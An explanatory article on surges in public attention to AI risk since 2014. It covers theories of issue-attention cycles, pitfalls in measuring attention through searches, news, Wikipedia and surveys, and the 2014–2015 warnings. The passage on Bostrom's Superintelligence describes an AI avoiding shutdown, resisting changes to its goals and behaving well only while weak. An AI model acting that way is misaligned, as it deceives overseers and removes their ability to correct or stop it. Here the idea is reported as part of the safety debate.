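# Waves of public attention to AI risk since 2014

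## What is a wave of public attention, and why do such waves rise and fall?

Public attention to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has come in waves since 2014. In each wave, newspapers, politicians and ordinary people talked about those dangers far more than they had a year or two before. After the first two waves, the talk died down. Computer scientists had discussed the possibility of machines escaping human control since the middle of the twentieth century, but mostly among themselves until 2014.

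The phrase "AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common beyond the technology. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or spreading disinformation. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off a system that behaves in ways they do not want. Social harms include discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Extinction is the worst possible outcome of misuse, accidents or loss of control, more than a separate danger. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many who warn of existential risk have in mind superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

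Official documents divide along the same lines. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, sorts them by whether they address problems of present systems, such as opaque or discriminatory algorithms, problems of future ones, such as superintelligence, or both. A British House of Lords committee put cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation first. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and without early warning.

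Attention is different from concern and salience. Attention is how much people search for, read, write or talk about a subject in a given period. Concern is how worried they say they are when asked, whether or not they have been thinking about the subject. Salience is how high the subject ranks among everything else they care about, for instance when they vote.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British attention to climate change fell by more than half, while concern about it barely changed. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) counted British tweets that carried a location tag. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of them in the year to February 2020, and in 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. The researchers also surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. On three of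 four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, the answers did not change significantly, and on the fourth they fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The survey also partly measured salience by asking which was the bigger threat to the future of the world. Climate change was chosen by 55 per cent and COVID-19 by 33 per cent, though the two were level when the question was about the United Kingdom alone. A full measure of salience would compare climate change with jobs, health care and the other issues voters weigh.

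### The waves in outline

- 2014–2015: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave warnings that newspapers carried around the world, and in January 2015 researchers signed an open letter on keeping AI safe and beneficial.
- 2016–2021: Talk of extinction receded. Reporters and scholars wrote more about systems already in use, such as biased software and facial recognition.
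- 2022–2023: The company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Two open statements followed in the spring of 2023, one asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems and one naming extinction as a risk. By that autumn existential risk had come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
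- 2024: Attention declined, though companies went on releasing more capable models.
- 2025: In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, and race framing spread, that is, the habit of presenting AI mainly as a contest between countries or companies that must be won. Public concern about the technology rose later in the year.
- 2026: By several polls, the strongest surge so far.

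### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The public can take up a danger, drop it while it remains unsolved, and later take it up again. The American economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the classic explanation in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about his country's sudden enthusiasm for the environment. He noticed that public opinion had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that attention to most domestic "crises" follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, and tracks that cycle more closely than it tracks real conditions.

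The cycle has five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. The second stage, alarmed discovery, often follows dramatic events. Downs's example is the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967. People in this stage also feel what he calls euphoric enthusiasm, a confidence that society can solve the problem soon and without changing how it is organised. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. They find that part of it comes from arrangements that benefit them. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive. Interest declines in the fourth stage, because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others are bored. By this time, a newer issue is usually entering the alarmed discovery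 stage.

In the last stage, which Downs calls post-problem, the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the height of interest tend to survive, as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived the "War on Poverty" that created it. Interest also revives from time to time. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore get more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared the activity of American government bodies with public concern and found that activity peaked during the height of concern or just after it. If the same holds for AI, new laws and institutes should cluster late in a wave, and some should arrive after public interest has begun to fall.

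Downs thought that only some problems follow this pattern, and that those problems generally have three features to some degree. Only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause the suffering bring real benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. AI risk fits some of these features better than others.

The suffering minority that Downs had in mind was usually less than 15 per cent of the population, which can be millions of people but is too few to hold everyone else's attention. The social harms of AI fit this condition well enough. A biased program may reject a job applicant, for example, and most other applicants will never hear of it. Extinction fits badly, because it would affect everybody and has not happened. Downs was describing a problem that goes on hurting some people after the public has looked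 away, so that reporters can return and find it there. A forecast has no victims yet, and the absence of sufferers does not satisfy his condition. The share of people harmed by AI could also grow. If AI took work from a large part of the population, the issue would lose the feature that, on Downs's account, lets the majority forget it.

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) explains in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* why forecasts hold attention poorly. People come to feel at risk by living through bad outcomes or by hearing them described, and living through them has the stronger effect. Delayed, abstract and statistical dangers, she argues, seldom produce the gut reaction that moves people to act. In one experiment she reports, participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9; in the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid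 nothing. Of the people who read a summary of the decks, 72 per cent preferred the certain $9, compared with only 24 per cent of those who learned about the decks by drawing cards for as long as they liked. People who had mostly drawn good cards gave less weight to the rare bad one.

The result suggests one way a warning about AI could wear off, though applying it to AI is an extrapolation from card decks. A person hears that experts see some chance of catastrophe and is impressed, but then uses a chatbot every day for a year and nothing terrible happens, like drawing a long run of $10 cards. Weber adds that experience makes people volatile, because when a rare event does occur, they give it too much weight while it is recent. On this view, a serious accident with AI could cause more alarm than years of argument had.

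The beneficiaries are easier to identify. Users get help with their work, companies and investors earn money, and governments hope for growth and military strength. All of them would give something up if the technology slowed, just as drivers would have given something up for cleaner air. AI still fits Downs's account imperfectly, because the products people enjoy are not quite the same as the systems they are told to fear. A voter could keep today's chatbot and oppose building a superintelligence, giving up only benefits that voter has never had. The companies that want to build it would lose much more, so the resistance that Downs expected from a whole population of beneficiaries may come from a smaller, better organised group. Some people are also on both sides, such as a programmer who works faster with AI and expects to lose their job to it.

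AI risk fits Downs's description least well on excitement. Downs held that a problem must stay dramatic to hold the public's attention because, in the words that Simonpoli (2023) quotes from him, much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". Poor public transport offers little drama, but machines that outwit their makers have filled novels and films for generations, and every new model gives journalists something to try out and describe. Extinction, however, provides no pictures. Television could show the riots of the 1960s every night, and when it stopped doing so, interest in their causes fell sharply. With a warning about the future, television can show only the person giving it, and open letters become less newsworthy as more are published.

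AI also doesn't fit Downs's observation that conditions are usually far worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards. The systems that people ignored in 2013 were much weaker than those of any later wave, so attention may rise because the technology has advanced, not because of a cycle. The decline is a better test of Downs. If he is right, attention should start to fall once people see how much they would have to give up for a remedy, even if no rival crisis has appeared and the danger is as large as before. It should then settle above the level at which the wave began.

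### Limited room, signal events and finite worry

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) proposed a different mechanism in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They argue that attention is scarce, and that people who promote problems compete for it in public arenas such as newspapers, courts, parliaments, films, foundations and research communities. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, lists what helps a claim get into an arena: drama, novelty, the backing of political and economic interests, a fit with how the arena works, and a link to wider cultural preoccupations. Success in one arena helps in the next, which is why a few problems reach what Hilgartner and Bosk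 call celebrity status. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the model, most problems remain at the margins, and a middle group survives through the work of professionals and activists.

The internet has not removed the limit. Maratea studied blogs in the mid-2000s and found that they added room for claims but gave people no more time to read them; almost 90 per cent of the blogs drew fewer than 100 visits a day. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 depressed coverage of other risks. The arenas model therefore predicts that attention to AI risk will decline when an election, a war or an epidemic takes the space, even if nobody has grown bored with the subject or considered the cost of dealing with it. Unlike Downs's account, the model also predicts that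 the content of the claims will change. Because promoters must keep their claims fresh, a problem should return in successive definitions, each with its own frame, meaning the angle that suggests what the problem is and who should act. A second wave of attention to AI risk should therefore be about something noticeably different from the first.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues start from the event in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), whereas Hilgartner and Bosk start from competition. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to know why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was unlikely to kill anyone and yet led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power. Information about a hazard passes through "amplification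 stations" (scientists, agencies, news media, activists, friends), which strengthen some parts of the message and weaken others. The reaction then spreads to other companies and industries. A train wreck with many deaths may disturb few people beyond the bereaved, because everyone understands trains, but a small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory suggests that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. A signal event is one that people read, as they do such a mishap, as a sign of danger larger than the harm it did. Kasperson and colleagues include events that hurt nobody, such as officials resigning for reasons of conscience, from which the public may infer that the managers are hiding something.

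This account suits AI better than Downs's in one respect, because it does not require that anyone is already being harmed. If it is right, each wave should begin with an event that can be dated, and the reaction should be larger the more unfamiliar and poorly controlled the event makes AI look. Open disagreement among experts should add to the alarm wherever people already fear the technology. The framework explains much less about how waves end. It is also easy to apply too loosely, because after a surge almost any earlier event can be called the signal that started it. Bryce and colleagues note complaints that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred, and cite work in which broad coverage amplified a risk without any single triggering event.

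The remaining explanation is a limit within each person. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 1991 to describe how people worry less about one risk as they worry more about another. Farmers in the Argentine Pampas, for example, worried less about politics as they saw more risk from the climate. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished this from a finite pool of attention and used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test both. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention to threats, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* instead concludes that the evidence supports a finite pool of worry, because days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths had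 fewer tweets about climate change. But tweet counts measure attention, so this result fits Sisco and colleagues' conclusion and doesn't test whether worry is finite.

The British survey supports the same conclusion, but its result may not apply to a newer issue such as AI. Earlier studies had found that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate had since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which a new crisis no longer pushes out. AI did not have that standing in 2015 and may not have had it in 2023. If people talk less about AI during a war or recession but report as much worry about it as before, the pool-of-worry hypothesis fails, and limited room in the arenas is the better explanation. Testing this requires separate data series for attention and concern.

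The same idea underlies a dispute within AI about crowding out, the claim that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Here the claim is that talk of extinction distracts from bias or disinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. This is evidence against the idea that each person has a small, fixed amount of attention to divide among risks. It does not settle what happens in a newsroom or a ministry, where, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, risks may still compete for funding, expertise and regulators' time.

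## How can public attention to AI risk be measured?

Public attention to AI risk can be measured by counting web searches, online comments, views of encyclopedia articles or newspaper articles, or by polling people. Each method covers a different activity. A count of searches misses a person who only hears about a rogue chatbot on the radio. A count of newspaper articles reflects what editors thought worth printing, and can include many articles about extinction that few people read. The sources also start at different dates and have changed their methods over time, so whether one wave appears larger than another often depends on the source used.

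### Google searches

Google Trends is a free tool that charts the popularity of search terms since 2004. It is the quickest way to draw a picture of the waves, and it is easy to misread because it never shows how many people searched. The tool first works out what share of all searches in a place and period contained the term. It then compares that share with the highest one in the window, meaning the whole stretch of time on the chart:

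score = 100 × (the term's share of searches in the period ÷ its highest share in the window)

In *Google search data for psychological scientists*, Moon and Barlev (2026) call the results "proportions of proportions". The following example uses invented numbers for "AI risk" searches.

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share per million | Score on a January–March chart | Score on a January–April chart |
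|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,000 | 1,000 million | 2 | 33 | 7 |
| February | 6,000 | 1,000 million | 6 | 100 | 20 |
| March | 6,600 | 1,200 million | 5.5 | 92 | 18 |
| April | 36,000 | 1,200 million | 30 | – | 100 |

People searched for the term more often in March than in February, but the score fell because searches for everything else grew faster. April's higher share then cut February's score from 100 to 20, although February's share of searches had not changed. If the share rose to 600 per million in May, February and March would both score 1, since Google rounds to whole numbers. Because scores are relative to the highest point on the chart, a chart that ends in 2016 may show a large peak in 2015 where a chart that runs to 2026 shows a small one. Both are correct, but the shorter chart is better for judging whether 2015 stood out from the years around it, and the longer one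 for comparing 2015 with 2026. *Google Trends Data*, a method note for the OECD's website on AI policy, also warns against comparing levels between countries when each series has its own peak of 100.

The choice of search term matters as much as the arithmetic. Some people who search for "AI" want Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program, and the OECD's analysts had to remove such results. Searches for "AI risk" probably come from compliance officers as well as people frightened of AI, some of whom may type "will AI take over" instead. Google also offers "topics", which combine synonyms, misspellings and translations, but it does not publish their contents. Moon and Barlev found that the topic for weather seemed to leave out the Spanish words for it. Using a fixed phrase is especially risky over twelve years. If promoters of a problem keep redefining it, as the arenas model predicts, a phrase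 from 2015 will miss part of what alarmed people in 2026.

One way to measure public attention is to record whatever people suddenly start searching for. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) collects Google's daily lists of surging searches in 125 countries, which Google itself keeps for only seven days. The archive begins in November 2024, too late for the first two waves. Half of its 7.6 million surges lasted 3.3 hours or less, whereas a wave of attention can last a year.

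Scores for rare search terms are also unreliable. Google calculates scores from a random sample of searches, adds some random noise to protect privacy, and shows a zero when too few people searched for the term. A zero therefore means missing data, not a lack of interest. Moon and Barlev downloaded the same series on six different days and measured how well the copies agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Series without zeros averaged 0.95, and series with more than half zeros averaged 0.06. AAP's *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* explains that after the attack at Bondi in Sydney, some people mistook the noise in charts of rare terms for evidence of a conspiracy. A chart of searches for "AI existential risk" in a small country could mislead in the same way.

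Errors can also affect common terms. Google marks major changes of method at the start of 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2022. The 2016 and 2022 changes fall close to the end of the first wave and the start of the second, so a step in the data at either date may not reflect a change in public interest. On 6 November 2023, Moon and Barlev noticed that nearly every term they looked up had jumped or collapsed worldwide on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The anomalies were gone when they repeated the queries on later days. Anyone who had saved a chart of "AI safety" that week could have mistaken a false surge for an effect of the summit. *Correcting the Signal*, a post by TickerTrends, a company that sells search data, describes similar simultaneous surges across unrelated terms in mid-October 2025.

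A longer anomaly affected the most obvious search terms for this topic. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on Google Trends on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and on 2 August returned to their earlier path of slow growth. Nobody has established why. The European Commission's consultation on high-risk AI systems is an unlikely cause of eight weeks of heavy searching, because it was aimed at specialists and opened on 6 June, a day after the rise. Interest that follows news usually jumps and then fades, so a plateau with a sudden start and end looks more like automated searches or a change in Google's processing. Google admits that it sometimes leaves automated searches in the data, because removing them would reveal to the people responsible that it had detected them. A researcher who treated the plateau as real public interest would date the revival of 2025 to early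 June, and might look for an event to explain it.

Moon and Barlev advise checking a suspicious rise in searches by repeating the query on another day and looking at the related searches that Google lists beside the chart. When British searches on the topic of boredom jumped on 5 June 2023, the related searches showed that "ennui" had been the answer to that day's Wordle, a word puzzle. Boredom searches had also risen in March 2020, when Britain entered its first COVID-19 lockdown, but polls showed that people really did feel more bored then. For AI risk, a rise in searches is more trustworthy if news coverage and Wikipedia reading rose in the same weeks.

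Even a real rise in searches is little evidence of why people searched. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches about symptoms, went wrong partly because news of an outbreak led healthy people to look up the symptoms too. Searches for AI risk may likewise follow the headlines closely without showing whether readers were worried. *Internet search data and issue salience* (Mellon, 2014) tested American searches against answers to a Gallup poll question about the country's most important problem. Searches worked as a measure of salience for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, and less well for other issues. A similar test is needed before relying on them for AI.

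People now ask chatbots questions they once typed into Google, and Google Trends doesn't record those conversations. It also leaves out the searches that Google's own AI features run in the background. If people who use AI heavily are also the most curious about its dangers, search data will increasingly understate attention to AI risk.

### News coverage

The number of articles a newspaper prints on AI risk can rise while their share of all its articles falls. Suppose a newspaper prints 50 articles on AI risk among 50,000 in one year and 60 among 100,000 the next. The count has risen by a fifth, but the share has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06 per cent. The share is the better measure of how much room editors gave the subject, while the count is closer to how many warnings a devoted reader could have seen.

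Some researchers instead measure the share of AI articles that mention danger, which can move in the opposite direction from both other measures. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles about AI to 1,000, and from 20 about its dangers to 100, it publishes five times as many articles about danger, but their share of its AI coverage falls from 20% to 10%. This matters when a new product prompts many reviews and business stories. A study may then report that coverage "became less fearful" in a year when the public read more about danger than ever before.

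Large archives let researchers make such counts without subscribing to every paper. Media Cloud lets users search online news stories by keyword, country and outlet. The GDELT Project monitors news worldwide in many languages and can report coverage of a subject as a share of everything it collects. Both archives add and lose outlets over time, and one agency story may appear on hundreds of sites, so a long series should use a fixed list of outlets and remove duplicates. Keywords cause the same problems here as in searches. For example, "existential risk" returns stories about nuclear war and climate change, and misses stories about a rogue AI that never use the phrase.

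Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided part of the keyword problem by having people read the text. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from over three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was really about AI, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then counted the relevant articles in each year as a share of everything the newspaper published.

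Coverage declined after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009, five years before the first wave of public warnings. The researchers could not say why, though they note that machine learning with neural networks was reviving at the time and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists on the long-term future of their field. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. Because AI articles also took up more of the newspaper, readers' exposure to this fear grew even faster.

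The evidence for that tripling is weaker than the three million articles suggest, because the workers found only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years. That is fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change the trend. Because such mentions were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. They checked this rule on military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it flagged were false positives. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. The looser rule inflates the level in every year but probably distorts the trend less.

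Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control of AI rose there too, so the rise did not only reflect the choices of one newspaper's editors. It may still have been limited to people who read the news or argue online. Their data stop in 2016, and later studies have used other newspapers and methods. For example, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sanguinetti and Palomo compared headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found more coverage and a darker tone afterward. Combining such studies into one trend line would be a mistake, because a change of newspaper or coding rule can look like a real change in attention.

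### Social media and Wikipedia

Social media posts show what people say without being asked by a pollster or selected by an editor, but they overrepresent people who post a lot. A few thousand researchers, campaigners and enthusiasts can make AI risk look like a national conversation, and automated accounts can add to it. Platforms also decide which posts their users see, so a change in ranking can produce a surge by itself.

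Researchers have also lost much of their access to social media data. Evensen and colleagues could count British tweets about climate change in 2020 because Twitter then gave academics cheap access to its data. The company, now called X, ended free access in 2023, and Reddit began charging for large-scale use the same year. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. These changes came during and just after the second wave. Researchers can therefore describe talk about AI risk on Twitter in 2015 in more detail than on X in 2026, and few social media measures cover every wave in the same way.

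Wikipedia still publishes how many times each article is viewed. These are absolute counts, so a later peak does not make earlier figures smaller. Someone who opens the article on existential risk from AI has probably shown more interest than someone who scrolled past a headline. However, the current page-view series begins in July 2015, after the open letter and most of the warnings of the first wave.

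Raw counts of Wikipedia page views need cleaning. Pew Research Center (2026) counted only human visits and dropped any page that got less than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of its traffic from mobile devices, a pattern that suggests bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra, whose views were inflated because Google's voice assistant suggested her as an example of what to ask. A similar prompt in an AI product could send millions of people to an article on superintelligence. Pew reports that bots and other automated programs produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia views in 2025, nearly half as many as people make in an average year. Human views were running about 8 per cent below the previous year's, so an article whose readership held steady in 2025 was getting a larger share of them, which a count of its views would not show.

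### Asking people what comes to mind

Surveys can reach people who never search, post or read about AI, but the wording of a question may suggest the idea to them. A prompted question offers AI as a possible answer, usually in a list, while an unprompted question leaves respondents to think of it themselves. Unprompted awareness of AI risk is the share of respondents who name AI as a possible cause of extinction when the question doesn't mention it.

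In the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things that might wipe out humanity within a century. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI. When the polling company YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17 per cent picked AI or robots. By contrast, 58 per cent named climate change unprompted and 38 per cent picked it from the list. Part of the difference for climate change arose because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while those given the list seem to have picked about two. Picking fewer answers should also have lowered the list figure for AI, yet it was almost twice the unprompted figure. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may think of it but feel silly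 writing it down. A prompted question is therefore a poor measure of how many people have AI risk on their minds, though it may show fairly well how many would take a warning seriously.

The longest series of unprompted surveys comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to reduce existential risks by informing the public. It asks Americans to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware, but not those who write only "technology". Each survey had about 300 respondents. The organisation's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results up to August 2026.

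Survey figures can change by chance alone. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives an answer, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 people and a share of 34 per cent, the margin is 5.4 percentage points either way. The margin on a change between two surveys is larger, because both figures are uncertain.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Change since last survey (points) | Margin on the change (points) |
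|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

The last two rises clearly exceed the margin, but the rise from 12 to 15 per cent does not, so awareness may not have changed that year. The rise from 7 to 12 per cent barely exceeds it, and would not have done so if the Observatory had judged one answer differently in each of those two surveys. The first survey took place in the month after ChatGPT's release, so the series has no baseline from before the second wave. It also has no data between April 2024 and December 2025, so it cannot show whether awareness fell as the second wave faded, or at what point it began to rise again.

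The Observatory suggests that awareness is rising faster, but says it has too few surveys to be sure. Awareness rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by 1.25 points a month after that, the same pace as in the first months after ChatGPT's release. But the difference between the two recent rates, 0.8 points a month, is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the figures fit a steady rise almost as well as an accelerating one.

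All these margins assume a random sample, which the Observatory did not have. It recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Rethink Priorities used Prolific too, but weighted its results by age, education, region, vote and other traits. People who do online tasks in their spare time may know more about AI than their neighbours, and a larger sample would not correct that. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but the people on Prolific may have changed since 2022. Otto calls the method rough in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's post on the December 2025 survey, and says that some respondents plainly did not take the questions seriously. The rise from 7 to 34 per cent is far too large to be sampling error, and it points the same way as the polls of autumn 2026. The 34 per cent figure is weak evidence of the exact share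 of Americans who think of AI when they think of extinction.

Unprompted awareness can keep rising while searches and headlines fall, because searches reflect what people do in a given month, while awareness reflects everything they have learned and not yet forgotten. Suppose 3 per cent of the population learn of the danger each month during a wave, and afterwards only 0.5 per cent learn of it each month while 0.2 per cent forget. The number of people learning of it each month has fallen by five-sixths, but awareness is still growing. People who already know the argument also have less reason to look it up. Because respondents can give only three answers, AI can also enter someone's list when another fear leaves it. If people stop worrying about pandemics as COVID-19 recedes, AI may move up without anyone having heard a new warning.

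Knowing of a danger is also very different from wanting politicians to deal with it first. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked Americans, again without offering a list: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026, the advancement of computers and technology stands at 1 per cent. This is consistent with the Observatory's 34 per cent, because a respondent can put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction within a century, think extinction very unlikely, and name the cost of living as today's most important problem. Gallup's question is a much stricter test, since respondents have to consider AI more important than prices, immigration and the government itself. It may also miss some concern about AI, because a respondent who fears losing a job to a machine may answer "unemployment".

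## What set off the first wave of warnings in 2014 and 2015?

The first wave began with an article, a book and some remarks, not a disaster. Most of the people whose warnings reached the widest audience were already famous for something other than AI.

### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* printed an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and the four warned readers not to dismiss its subject as science fiction. They wrote that no physical law stops people from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain. A machine that surpassed its designers could then repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. They argued that the effects of AI would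 depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. They compared humanity's response to AI to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and telling it to call when it got here. They added that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). Tegmark also helped to found another, the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

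Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared two months later, in July. Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might dominate humans. Great intelligence can serve almost any goal, including a trivial one. Whatever its goal, a system would have reasons to gather resources, to avoid being switched off and to stop people from changing its goal. It might behave well while it was weak and stop once it no longer needed to. If it also improved itself quickly, people might get no second chance, so they would have to learn how to control such a system before building one. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

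In June, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told the television channel CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* On 24 October, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event on aeronautics, he said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Most of the questions at the event were about space travel, but one audience member asked about AI, according to Payne (2014), in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event*.

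Hawking gave his best-known warning in a similar way, when the BBC asked him on 2 December about the new software that helped him speak. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". For balance, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time". But the two men disagreed less than the article implies, because Carpenter also expected full AI within a few decades and thought nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them.

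### The open letter and its headlines

On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute organised it and invited no journalists. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Good described, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

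FLI published an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) records that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, research directors at Google and Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the pioneers of deep learning, a method in which programs learn from large amounts of data. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mild. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn to avoid "potential pitfalls". They asked for research on making AI systems do what people want. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence,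 or ask for a pause or regulation. An attached list of research topics did include superintelligence, along with employment, privacy and weapons.

Statt (2015) opened his report for the news site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. Live Science's report was fairly accurate despite its headline, *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. Another 2015 article had a sober headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*.

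Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who worked on the letter, told *Popular Science* that its purpose had been to calm the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks the law by digging too far into an applicant's data ("An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence", 2015). Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. The headlines misreported the letter, but they came closer than the letter did to what worried some of its organisers. FLI existed to reduce existential risks, and its conference had given a whole session to the intelligence explosion. Days after the letter, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research and spoke of scenarios from which civilisation would not recover. *Popular Science* then added a note admitting that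 it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

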